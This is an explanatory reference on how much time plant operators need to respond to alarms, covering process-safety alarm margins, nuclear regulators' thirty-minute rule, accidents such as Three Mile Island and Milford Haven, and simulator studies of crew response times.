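Liquid flows at 600 cubic metres an hour into a storage tank with a surface area of 300 square metres, so the level rises one metre every 30 minutes. The control system should stop the flow at 14 metres but fails to. An alarm sounds at 14.5 metres, and the tank overflows at 15.5 metres.

The operator can stop the flow with a second valve. The table assumes that the operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to act. It also shows what happens if the flow is twice as fast.

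| | 600 m³/h | 1,200 m³/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fault to overflow (process safety time) | 45 min | 22.5 min |
| Alarm level to overflow | 30 min | 15 min |
| Delay in the sensor and alarm | 1 min | 1 min |
| Valve closing | 2 min | 2 min |
| Flow stopping after the valve closes | 1 min | 1 min |
| Time available to the operator | 26 min | 11 min |
| Time required by the operator | 13 min | 13 min |
| Time margin | 13 min | −2 min |

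Doubling the flow cuts the operator's time by more than half, because the sensor and the valve respond no faster. Lowering the alarm to 14 metres would give the operator more time, but it would also make the alarm sound at the end of every normal filling.

Many processes don't change at a steady rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check such calculations with a computer simulation of the plant. They examined three hazards in a unit that separates xylene: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a column, and a falling liquid level. In all three, the time from the alarm to the design limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that the alarm guideline EEMUA 191 recommends for safety alarms. They concluded that an alarm would not be an effective protection layer against any of the three hazards.

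### When an operator counts as a protection layer

In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of a fault by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. If the tank's level control fails once in ten years, and the operator fails to prevent one overflow in ten, the tank overflows once in 100 years. A company that tolerates only one overflow in 10,000 years would also need an automatic shutdown that fails no more than one time in 100.

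Engineers normally credit an operator with a failure probability of 0.1, as in this example. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017), a consultant's paper that draws on US industry guidelines, sets several conditions for this credit. An operator whose mistake caused the problem can't count as a safeguard against it, because the tiredness or misunderstanding behind the mistake may persist. The alarm must not depend on equipment whose failure caused the problem. Operators also need instructions and regular practice, and the company has to check that they can respond in time. Purdue University teaching slides add that someone must always staff the place where the alarm sounds, and that engineers may count the operator only once.

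An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows why the equipment matters as much as the person. Akintoye and Harrow describe how a tank's level sensor failed, so the operator got no high-level alarm to respond to, however much time was available. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded.

Recommendations for the minimum time to allow for an operator's response vary widely. Bridges accepts just over 5 minutes for a response from the control room and just over 10 for one in the plant. The Purdue slides give about 20 minutes, EEMUA 191 gives 20 to 30, and nuclear designers typically use 30.

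Bridges also limits the response to half the process safety time. At the lower flow rate, the response to the overfilling tank takes 17 minutes, including equipment delays. The process safety time is 45 minutes if it is measured from the fault, and half of that is 22.5 minutes, so the operator qualifies. But Akintoye and Harrow measure it from the alarm setting, which gives 30 minutes, and half of that is 15, so the operator doesn't qualify. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee said that people often misuse the term "process safety time". The committee was therefore defining a new term, "maximum equipment response time", for the next version of the standard.

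### Where the ten minutes and the 0.1 come from

The 10-minute allowance for a decision comes from nuclear control rooms. Bridges cites data Swain published in 1983, which suggest that an operator has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly with at least 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. For simple processes that need little diagnosis, Bridges allows 5 minutes.

A 10% chance of a wrong diagnosis accounts for the whole 0.1 probability of failure, even before counting mistakes in carrying out the response. If operators also make a mistake in 3% of their actions, they fail in 12.7% of cases. If the total time available is only just over 5 minutes, a 5-minute decision leaves almost no time for detection and action, so few responses could qualify at that minimum.

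If the operator has less than 15 minutes, Bridges requires more than expert opinion to support the 0.1 error probability. One option is a calculation adapted from a nuclear method. It starts with an error probability of 0.0008 for something a person practises several times a day, then multiplies it for worse conditions. In Bridges' example, slight fatigue doubles the probability, poor rules for spoken communication triple it, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by 16.5. The result is 0.079, which is just low enough. Practising only once a year would raise it above 0.1, and barely adequate time would multiply it by a further ten. The multipliers are too rough to distinguish reliably between 0.079 and 0.1, but they show how easily an operator could fall short.

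Bridges prefers to measure responses in drills. At a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms that depend on them, testing every operator on every alarm would take 2,600 drills. A smaller sample of 29 drills without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1. ISA (2016), the professional society for automation engineers, questioned whether a designer could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms.

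### How alarm rate affects response time

ISA defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", according to Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands. An operator may be able to respond in time to one alarm but not to many that arrive together.

Researchers at Louisiana State University used a pipeline simulator to measure how alarm rate affects performance. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, tested 39 volunteers and found that performance fell sharply when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms per ten minutes. A 2015 journal article on the work, published under the same title, recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

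Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour sessions with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. At the highest rate, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue formed. At 26 seconds each, an operator can handle about 23 of the 30 alarms in ten minutes. After an hour, about 42 would be waiting, adding another 18 minutes of work.

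The operators made time for the important alarms by spending less on low-priority ones. Experience also helped, but only at the higher alarm rate. Professionals and students performed about equally at 10 alarms per ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A drill with a single alarm could therefore fail to show a large difference between operators.

Allowing ten minutes for a decision can be reasonable even though operators in these experiments handled an alarm in 20 seconds. The participants had no other work, and they did not have to walk to valves or diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a real plant. The figures are also averages, while a failure probability of 0.1 depends on the slowest tenth of responses.

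Alarm rates in real plants can exceed those in the experiments. Chemical Processing cites a UK government study in which average monthly peaks were 31 to 50 alarms per ten minutes at 95% of the control consoles. EEMUA's guideline describes more than 20 alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset as hard to cope with.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after a lightning storm disturbed the plant. One control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not flow out.

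Five hours is far more than any of the recommended minimum times. But in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At the speeds measured in the pipeline simulator, two people sharing the work would have needed 44 to 60 minutes to deal with them all, and the most important alarm could have been anywhere among them.

Besides the alarm flood, HSE criticises the displays, which gave the operators no proper overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Even with fewer alarms, the operators might have struggled to find the fault, because they had a false valve reading and no overview. An engineer who calculated the available time from the filling rate alone would have missed all these problems.

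### Tools that save the operator time

Companies can reduce the number of alarms, automate the routine part of the response, or do both. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test of these options with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. The operators faced a compressor shutdown in a realistic simulator and had to make the plant safe while finding a valve that the display wrongly showed as closed.

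Better alarm design cut alarms from about 250 to 5, and automation cut control actions from about 120 to 8. Both made the operators feel less overloaded, but only automation clearly reduced the amount of gas the plant burned off before they found the faulty valve. Fewer alarms alone may not have saved much time because the operators still had to take about 120 control actions. They knew that a valve would fail, so they probably found it sooner than they would have in a real emergency.

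Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. In two simpler faults, participants with the adviser switched to manual control sooner and restored normal pressure faster than those with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures.

The third fault caused an alarm flood, and participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field worker was assumed to be fixing the cooling. The adviser made no significant difference to reaction times or errors during this fault, but with only 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Prioritising the alarms reduced errors during the flood but did not make people react faster.

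The adviser combined a Bayesian network with reinforcement learning, as the same team explains in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The adviser's weak result in the flood is therefore poor evidence of what newer AI models could do.

### The cost of an unneeded shutdown

An automatic shutdown avoids the operator's delay, but it can also stop a plant that was in no danger. A refinery can easily lose more than $1 million an hour during such a shutdown, according to *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper by the safety consultancy exida. At $1 million an hour, one false 12-hour shutdown every five years would cost an average of $2.4 million a year.

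Shutdowns also carry risks. According to Chemical Processing, leaks become more likely during an outage because pressures and temperatures change suddenly. Bridges considers recognising false alarms, and so avoiding unneeded shutdowns, one of the main advantages of a human operator. But the operators at Milford Haven kept the plant running when they should have shut it down, and the cost of a shutdown gives any operator a reason to wait.

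Designers can reduce false shutdowns by requiring two sensors to agree, as the redesigned MCAS does. In Bridges's example, a storage vessel's inlet valve closes only if both level sensors read high. If each sensor independently misses a high level 1% of the time, this arrangement misses it about 2% of the time. If any two of three sensors can trigger the shutdown, the miss rate falls to about 0.03%, although a fault that affects all the sensors at once would raise it.

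A plant can also let the operator respond first and keep an automatic shutdown as a backup. In the tank example, the shutdown could start at 15.1 metres. At 600 cubic metres an hour, the level takes 18 minutes to rise from the alarm to that point, and the operator's whole response takes 17, so the operator can just avoid the shutdown. At 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the level reaches that point in 9 minutes, before the operator has finished deciding. The automatic system then has 6 minutes to stop the flow and needs 4.

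## The thirty-minute rule in nuclear plants

European nuclear regulators normally expect a reactor to stay safe for about thirty minutes after a fault even if nobody in the control room does anything. This is more cautious than the practice in refineries, which may count on an operator who has only five or ten minutes to respond to an alarm.

The first automatic action is to shut down the reactor. WENRA's *Safety reference level for existing reactors* (2020), a set of common requirements from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, calls for a system that can do this in 4 to 6 seconds. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still gives off heat and will melt if it loses its cooling water. The thirty-minute rule covers the systems that supply that water and any other safety system the plant needs early in a fault.

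### Three versions of the rule

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains its version of the rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors. If a fault could become dangerous in less than about thirty minutes, the safety systems should start automatically. Operators should then not need to act for about thirty minutes.

WENRA sets the same period for existing reactors but allows exceptions. A design may depend on the crew acting sooner if the company running the plant can justify it, gives them clear written procedures and has them practise regularly in a full simulator.

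The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* advises analysts not to count on operator action until a cautiously chosen period has passed, and to justify that period for each reactor design. It gives thirty minutes for actions in the control room and sixty for actions elsewhere in the plant, but only as examples. ONR describes the guide as requiring a minimum of thirty minutes, which is stronger than the guide's wording.

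The regulators also count the thirty minutes from different moments. WENRA counts from the event that causes the fault, while ONR counts from when the operators receive an indication that the plant needs a safety system. These moments are often almost simultaneous, but if a slow leak takes ten minutes to set off an alarm, the crew has thirty minutes from the alarm under ONR's version and only twenty under WENRA's. However, WENRA separately requires that the staff have enough time to understand the situation.

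ONR may soon start counting the thirty minutes from the same point as WENRA. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) counts approximately thirty minutes "from the fault". The public consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The new wording may only be a simplification, but it would give the crew less time when an alarm comes late.

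### From the fault to a safe plant

ONR gives its inspectors a timeline for checking any action that a company wants to count on.

| Point | What happens |
|---|---|
| $T_0$ | The plant needs a safety system |
| $T_1$ | The operators receive an indication of this |
| $T_p$ | They have diagnosed the problem and are ready to act |
| $T_2$ | The earliest moment at which the analysis may assume that they act |
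| $T_c$ | They complete the action |
| $T_3$ | The last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe |
| $T_4$ | The plant is in a safe, stable state |

The time available to the operators runs from $T_1$ to $T_3$. The analyst estimates how long they need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, but may not use a figure below thirty minutes. With times in minutes, the test is

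$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30,\; T_p), \qquad T_c = T_2 + \text{time to carry out the action}, \qquad T_c < T_3$$

In this invented example, a pipe breaks and a pump immediately starts injecting water from a tank at one cubic metre a minute. The operators have to open valves to a second tank before the first runs dry. They get an alarm after 1 minute, then need 12 minutes to work out what has happened and 8 more to open the valves. The last column shows a fault that is much harder to diagnose.

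| | 55 m³ tank | 35 m³ tank | 55 m³ tank, hard diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm ($T_1$) | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Ready to act ($T_p$) | 13 min | 13 min | 50 min |
| Earliest credited action ($T_2$) | 31 min | 31 min | 50 min |
| Valves open ($T_c$) | 39 min | 39 min | 58 min |
| First tank empty ($T_3$) | 55 min | 35 min | 55 min |
| Result | passes by 16 min | fails by 4 min | fails by 3 min |

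With the smaller tank, a crew that worked as predicted would open the valves 21 minutes after the break and have 14 minutes to spare. The design still fails, because the company can't count on anything the crew does before minute 31. It would have to install a tank of more than 39 cubic metres, or make the valves open automatically.

The hard diagnosis fails because thirty minutes is a minimum, and a company can't use a minimum to claim that any crew will be ready by then.

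When a crew is ready early, ONR treats the gap between $T_p$ and $T_2$ as a margin for errors in the estimate. It also advises analysts to check whether a foreseeable delay would suddenly make the outcome much worse. In the example, opening the valves at minute 54 does no harm, but by minute 56 the pump has no water.

The thirty minutes apply only to the start of a fault. If new information arrives later, the company has to show that the crew has time to deal with it, but doesn't have to allow another thirty minutes.

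### Why thirty minutes

ONR states that the thirty-minute figure is "not based on a systematic analysis" of the time operators need. Any such analysis would produce different times for different faults and plants.

The data on diagnosis give no particular reason to choose thirty minutes either. On a smooth curve through the figures for 10 and 40 minutes that Bridges takes from Swain, the chance of a wrong diagnosis falls from about 3% at 20 minutes to a little under 2% at 30.

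ONR uses the rule to make companies install large enough automatic systems. It assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. Without a fixed period, a company could predict that its crew would respond in five minutes, install a smaller tank, and so depend on the crew when mistakes are most likely.

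The next table shows how the length of the period changes the first tank in the example, with the same crew and fault each time.

| Minimum period before a credited action | Valves open | Smallest tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 21 min | 21 m³ |
| 20 min | 29 min | 29 m³ |
| 30 min | 39 min | 39 m³ |
| 60 min | 69 min | 69 m³ |

A ten-minute rule would not change this design, because the crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose the fault, but the thirty-minute rule almost doubles the size of the tank.

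A fixed thirty-minute period avoids the need to estimate human performance for every fault, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly such an estimate can go wrong. The choice of thirty minutes over twenty or forty is arguably arbitrary. A fixed period is also easier to provide in a reactor than in a car or an aircraft, because a designer can usually add time by adding water.

### Origin and national versions

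Regulators were already concerned about early operator actions in the 1970s. Germany had a technical rule for reactor protection systems by March 1977, which KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985) replaced. German designers have traditionally used a thirty-minute criterion. In the United States, reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures raised the question of which safety actions had to be automatic. The NRC's plans for work on generic problems covered that question by November 1978, according to its *Issue 27*. It is less clear who first chose thirty minutes, or why.

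Some designs, particularly older ones, assume ten or twenty minutes instead of thirty. American practice relies more on timing real crews. In Europe, WENRA has made national rules more alike. When it revised its requirements after the Fukushima accident, its members included the regulators of 17 countries, among them Germany and Finland. World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima* reported that these regulators were expected to align their own rules with WENRA's.

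A thirty-minute period that allows exceptions can be less demanding in practice than a twenty-minute one that doesn't, so comparing the numbers alone can mislead.

### The first minutes at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known case of operators overriding a correct automatic action. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, all within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

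A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, although it suggested that the valve was shut.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which was the right response to a leak. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. Within about three minutes, they had stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

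The reactor was losing water faster than the pumps were replacing it. The water level in the pressuriser was misleading because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half the core eventually melted.

If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would almost certainly have stayed covered. They had enough time and acted quickly, but they had misdiagnosed the problem, so acting faster would only have cut the flow sooner.

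The accident is strong evidence for preventing operators from stopping a safety system that the plant still needs, but weaker evidence for the thirty-minute figure. The crew misunderstood the leak for more than two hours, so if the controls had been locked for only thirty minutes, they might well have cut the flow at minute 31.

### Starting and stopping a safety system

ONR allows an operator who sees that the plant will need a safety system to start it before the automatic signal does, as long as this doesn't impair the system's overall response. If the system fails to start or doesn't work properly, the operator may step in to restore it, even in the first thirty minutes. But during that period, the operator should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the plant's protection signal still requires it.

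This rests on a broader ONR principle, which has no thirty-minute limit, that operators should never be able to cancel a correct safety action. At Three Mile Island, low pressure started the pumps, and the operators cut the flow while pressure was still low. Under ONR's principle, the controls should have prevented this.

WENRA is less strict. It asks designers to minimise the likelihood that operators could defeat the protection system, but only in normal operation and the more common disturbances. For design basis accidents, the serious faults that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, it says the protection system should not prevent operators from taking correct actions.

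The different treatment makes sense if one mistake is much worse than the other. Starting an emergency pump unnecessarily may shut the plant for days, but stopping one that the plant needs can destroy the core. This is also why ONR is wary of early actions taken for commercial reasons. A company may allow them, but it has to show that they can't stop a safety system from doing its job.

On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the pilots needed to switch MCAS off, and a lock like ONR's would have removed their last defence. ONR's prohibition covers only correct actions, but operators in the control room may be unable to tell whether an action is correct. The outcome then depends on the protection signal, which can be wrong if its sensors are faulty.

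For that reason, ONR's draft principles also set requirements for sensors and displays. The most important safety systems should detect a fault in more than one way, preferably by measuring different quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Designers should minimise false activations and analyse their effects. Operators should also get direct confirmation that a safety system has worked, preferably from the equipment that carried out the action. The valve light at Three Mile Island did not give operators this direct confirmation.

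There are also good reasons to let operators add to what the automation does. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation*, a study from Sweden's nuclear regulator, describes events in which people rescued a plant after its automation failed, at Vandellòs in Spain in 1989, in Switzerland in 1996, and at Forsmark in Sweden in 2006. At Forsmark, two of the four emergency generators failed to supply power after an electrical disturbance, and the operators restored power by hand a little over 20 minutes later. If the thirty-minute rule had locked them out of the controls, they would have had to wait longer.

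Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten concludes that people are among a plant's most important protections, partly because they can improvise without written procedures or external power. It warns that too much automation can leave operators unaware of what is happening, while too little can overload them. The study looked for cases where people rescued the situation, so it can't show whether early interventions help more often than they harm. But it does show why operators should be allowed to act even when a rule says the plant must not depend on them.

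### When a company can count on faster action

The thirty-minute rule is a general principle, and ONR accepts that some actions need less time. It gives the example of a crane driver, who is already in control of the load. Few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop. The driver needs to do very little diagnosis, so thirty minutes would serve no purpose.

ONR applies the rule to all kinds of nuclear sites, whereas WENRA's requirement covers only reactors. Companies that run simpler facilities can argue that a full thirty minutes has little value. At a nuclear chemical plant, for example, the right response to some faults is to make the process safe and leave, which may take much less time. The company still has to support the time it proposes with analysis.

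Some existing reactors also depend on earlier actions, and the company has to show why it can't reasonably automate them. ONR expects a clear alarm, a simple action, feedback that the action has worked, and regular training focused on the decision. The estimate of the time required must account for the crew's other tasks and include a margin.

Actions outside the control room usually take longer. ONR accepts the IAEA's sixty minutes as a starting point early in a design, but not as a standard assumption. If the control room sends someone to turn a valve, the analyst should allow at least thirty minutes for diagnosis and then add each later step. Suppose passing on the instruction takes 3 minutes, putting on protective equipment and walking to the valve takes 20, and turning it takes 10. With thirty minutes for diagnosis, the total is 63 minutes, so an allowance of sixty would be slightly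 too short.

The IAEA notes that analysts in some countries may assume that the crew makes an additional error during the recovery, just as they assume that one piece of equipment fails.

### Probabilistic and severe-accident analysis

The rule applies only to the analysis of design basis accidents. Companies also estimate how often accidents would happen in a probabilistic analysis. For this, ONR wants the best estimate of how long people take to respond, because a cautious assumption would distort the result, for example by making one fault look more important than another.

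With the 35-cubic-metre tank, the crew has 34 minutes before the tank runs dry. Suppose their median time to open the valves is 15 minutes after the alarm. If their times are lognormal with the NRC's log standard deviation of 0.28, they are late about once in 600 faults. If the log standard deviation is 0.5, they are late about once in 20. A design that fails the thirty-minute test can therefore look quite safe or rather unsafe in a probabilistic analysis, depending on the assumed spread, and the fixed period protects against getting that spread wrong.

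The rule also doesn't apply to severe accidents, in which the fuel is already damaged or soon will be. The plant's normal protections have failed by then, so ignoring what the operators could do in the first half-hour would make little sense. The IAEA likewise allows best estimates of operator actions in accidents beyond the design basis.

But ONR tells inspectors to treat claims of early action in a severe accident with considerable caution. Operators know such accidents only from exercises and perhaps from simulators with limited models. Stress and uncertainty could also slow them. If a company can't support its claim, ONR expects it to change the plant's design or operation.

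### From thirty minutes to three days

Some recent reactors can go much longer without operator action. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to keep the core cool for 72 hours after a design basis accident with no operator action and no mains or generator power. The design relies on gravity, natural circulation, and water that runs from a tank above the containment and evaporates from the containment's surface. NuScale designed its small reactors to sit in a pool that can cool them indefinitely.

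A longer period needs more water, but not in proportion, because the fuel gives off less and less heat after shutdown. A standard approximation for this heat is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} = 0.0622\left[t^{-0.2} - (t + t_{\text{run}})^{-0.2}\right]$$

where $P_0$ is the reactor's full thermal power, $t$ the number of seconds since shutdown, and $t_{\text{run}}$ the number of seconds it had been running. After a year of operation, the heat is about 1% of full power an hour after shutdown and 0.4% after a day.

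| Period without operators | Heat released by a 3,400 MW reactor | Water needed to absorb it by boiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.09 million MJ | about 36 tonnes |
| 72 hours | 3.9 million MJ | about 1,500 tonnes |

The second period is 144 times as long as the first but needs only about 42 times as much water. These figures leave out leaks and other losses, so a real plant would need more. Still, 1,500 tonnes would fit in a tank about 12 metres high and 13 metres across, which is a practical size for a power station.

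Passive systems like these remove most of the pressure to diagnose a fault quickly. They can still fail, for instance if a valve that should open stays shut, so operators need displays that show whether the cooling is working. On the AP1000, someone also has to arrange more water after three days. WENRA requires each site to have enough supplies to last until it can confidently expect deliveries from outside.

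## How the United States tests nuclear operators against the clock

European regulators normally require that a plant not depend on its operators for a fixed thirty minutes. In the United States, a company can generally rely on operators to act sooner if it shows that its crews can finish in time, with a margin.

Operators at some American reactors have had to act early in an accident. After a pipe break, emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank, and at some plants the operators had to switch the pumps to another source before the tank ran dry. A bigger break left them less time. The NRC's *Item B-17*, which covers whether to automate such actions, lists this among the cases that prompted the question in 1978.

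### Minimum times for diagnosis and action

By then, American designers often followed an informal "ten-minute rule" that a plant should need no operator action in the first ten minutes. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, an early review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Bott and Haas found no written basis for the rule, and designers frequently used other periods. In 1973 the American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body, drafted a standard around it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, voted against the draft the next year. It wanted more automation and suggested much longer periods, such as an hour.

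The society's working group rewrote the draft to allow more time for rarer and more dangerous events. The version it released for trial in 1976 gave operators 10 minutes before they had to begin responding to a fairly common fault, and 20 minutes for the two more serious categories. By 1982 the three periods were 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Bott and Haas report that the group knew it had no data to justify such numbers. It went ahead because designers needed a consistent rule and, without one, regulators were deciding plant by plant.

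Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, describe how the draft built up a minimum time. A diagnosis interval of 5, 10 or 20 minutes came first. In it, the operators could recover from the initial shock, check that the automatic systems had worked, find the fault and plan a response. An action interval followed, with 45 seconds for each switch or control, including a check that it had worked. A later, separate set of actions got some extra time for reading the new indication and planning. For the first set of actions, the design had to satisfy

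$$T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{alarm}} \geq T_{\text{diagnosis}} + 45\text{ s} \times n + T_{\text{plant}}$$

where $T_{\text{limit}}$ is when the plant would exceed a safety limit, $n$ the number of controls, and $T_{\text{plant}}$ the time the equipment and the plant take to respond.

Suppose the operators have to work four controls and the plant then needs 5 minutes to respond. In the middle category, the limit must be at least 10 + 3 + 5 = 18 minutes after the alarm. If the limit is only 15 minutes after the alarm, the designer has to automate the action or change the plant. For a more common fault, the minimum would be 13 minutes, so the same design would pass.

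A pipe break belongs to the most serious category. With that category's 20 minutes, the 35-cubic-metre tank that fails the thirty-minute rule would pass.

The draft covered only whether operators would have time to correctly perform the actions that the safety analysis depends on. It did not cover harmful actions, so it would not have stopped the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting the flow of cooling water.

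### Timing crews in a simulator

The NRC paid Oak Ridge to find out how long operators take to respond to faults. For the 1982 study, Beare and colleagues recorded 24 crews from three companies during refresher training in a full copy of a boiling-water reactor's control room. The crews faced ten faults without knowing which was coming. A computer logged every switch position four times a second, and the researchers measured the time from the first sign of trouble to the first significant action in response.

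The table shows six of the ten faults. The 95th percentiles come from lognormal curves that the researchers fitted to the crews' times.

| Fault | Median | 95th percentile | Draft diagnosis interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump failure | 10 s | 54 s | 5 min |
| Condenser tube leak | 75 s | 321 s | 5 min |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 386 s | 5 min |
| Loss of off-site power | 12 s | 54 s | 10 min |
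| Relief valve failure | 89 s | 349 s | 10 min |
| Fuel damage | 7 s | 22 s | 20 min |

In eight of the ten faults, even the slow crews acted within the draft's interval. They exceeded it by about 20 seconds in the condenser leak. They also exceeded it in the loss of vacuum, but there the researchers started timing at the fault itself, and nearly every crew acted before the alarm sounded.

The times had no clear connection with how dangerous the fault was, although the draft based its intervals on that danger. Beare and colleagues think the information available to operators explains the times better. A pump failure set off a specific alarm and had an obvious remedy. When a relief valve opened, someone had to leave the main panels and read a recorder at the back of the room to find out which valve it was.

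These results don't justify cutting the 20 minutes for severe accidents. Only one fault in the study was in the most serious category, and the crews knew that nobody could get hurt. Their seven-second response to fuel damage was also part of the routine that follows any automatic shutdown. Operators memorise such steps and may carry them out before they know what has happened. Pilots on the 737 MAX likewise countered the first nose-down movement long before they understood its cause, if they ever did.

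The crews had four or five members, but two or three people usually run a reactor. The first person to respond set the crew's time, so a larger crew has an advantage. The chance that at least one member is faster than the typical operator is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, with four people and 75% with two.

Response times varied widely between crews. The fitted curves imply log standard deviations from about 0.45 to 1.3, whereas the NRC now suggests 0.28 for control-room actions. These figures are not quite comparable, because a first response of a few seconds can double in length more easily than a long task can. But crews took a minute and a half on average to deal with the relief valve, and the log standard deviation was still 0.83.

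### Simulator times and plant times

A crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky tested how much this matters in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (1982) by comparing simulator results with records of real events. Experienced operators were generally faster in the simulator, and their times varied less. Across all the events, the 95th percentile response time averaged five times the median. In real plants, operators took much longer to respond to faults that developed slowly than to sudden ones, but in the simulator they did not.

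In *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, Krois and Haas (1985) found that experienced boiling-water crews responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in plants. At that ratio, the median of 89 seconds for the relief valve would become 9 or 10 minutes in a plant. For less experienced crews at pressurised-water reactors, simulator times were about as long as plant times, or longer. A later analysis found closer agreement when the plant data came from the plant that the simulator copied.

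Krois and Haas call the comparison suggestive but not conclusive. Few real events had usable records. Operators wrote many of the logs by hand, often some time afterwards, and rounded times to the nearest minute, which is too coarse to measure a ten-second response. Operators in a plant may also take longer because a slow fault gives them no reason to hurry, just as drivers take longer when a car gives them more warning. The sixfold difference is therefore probably too large a correction for a real emergency, but a designer who made no correction would be assuming that crews are as alert on an ordinary night shift as during a test.

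The Oak Ridge programme timed 34 pressurised-water crews on 21 faults, as well as the 24 boiling-water crews. Its successor tested 36 more crews on four emergencies each. It also scored whether they did each task correctly and kept the plant within its limits. Crews with more experienced supervisors did not perform significantly better overall.

Later simulator studies, including several at the Halden research facility in Norway, have added more timings. Across three of these experiments, 23 licensed crews from four plants in two countries handled ten emergencies. The experiments measured the average time crews took for particular actions and how much that time varied between crews.

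### Time-reliability curves

Analysts turn such timings into a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a crew still hasn't responded after a certain time. The curve is the lateness formula from the start of this reference, calculated for every possible available time. One early version, the human cognitive reliability model, measured time in multiples of the median response so that one curve could apply to many faults. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) tested the model against timings from a full-scale simulator. The test supported the basic framework, but the results depended on the analyst's judgement.

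The relief valve example shows how sensitive a curve can be to its assumptions. The second column of the table uses the simulator's median of 89 seconds and log standard deviation of 0.83. The third assumes that crews in a plant take six times as long. The last uses the simulator times again but adds a 5% chance that the crew does the wrong thing, however much time it has.

| Time available | Late, simulator times | Late, six times slower | Late or wrong, simulator times |
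|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 7% | 75% | 12% |
| 10 min | 1.1% | 44% | 6.0% |
| 20 min | 0.09% | 16% | 5.1% |
| 30 min | 0.02% | 7% | 5.0% |

With 10 minutes available, the crew responds too late to about 1 in 90 faults or almost 1 in 2, depending on how much the analyst trusts the simulator. Using the simulator's median with the NRC's log standard deviation of 0.28 would make the chance of being late negligible even with 5 minutes available.

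The last column shows the main weakness of judging operators by time alone. Going from 5 minutes to 10 halves the chance of failure, but going from 10 to 30 barely changes it, because nearly all the remaining failures are mistakes. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984), the final report of the Oak Ridge programme, reached the same conclusion about the draft standard. It states that too little time may guarantee failure, but "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation".

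The programme's own data partly support them. Crews left out about 5% of the required steps that the researchers checked, and the crews that made more errors were not noticeably faster or slower than the others. This comparison is between crews, so it doesn't prove that extra time wouldn't help a particular crew. Many of the omissions may also have been harmless, so the 5% in the table is only an illustration.

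Even with written procedures, crews in a later set of 38 simulator runs at two sites sometimes had to assess the situation and plan for themselves because the procedures didn't fully cover it. How long this takes depends on whether someone has the right idea, and a curve based on simpler faults can't predict it.

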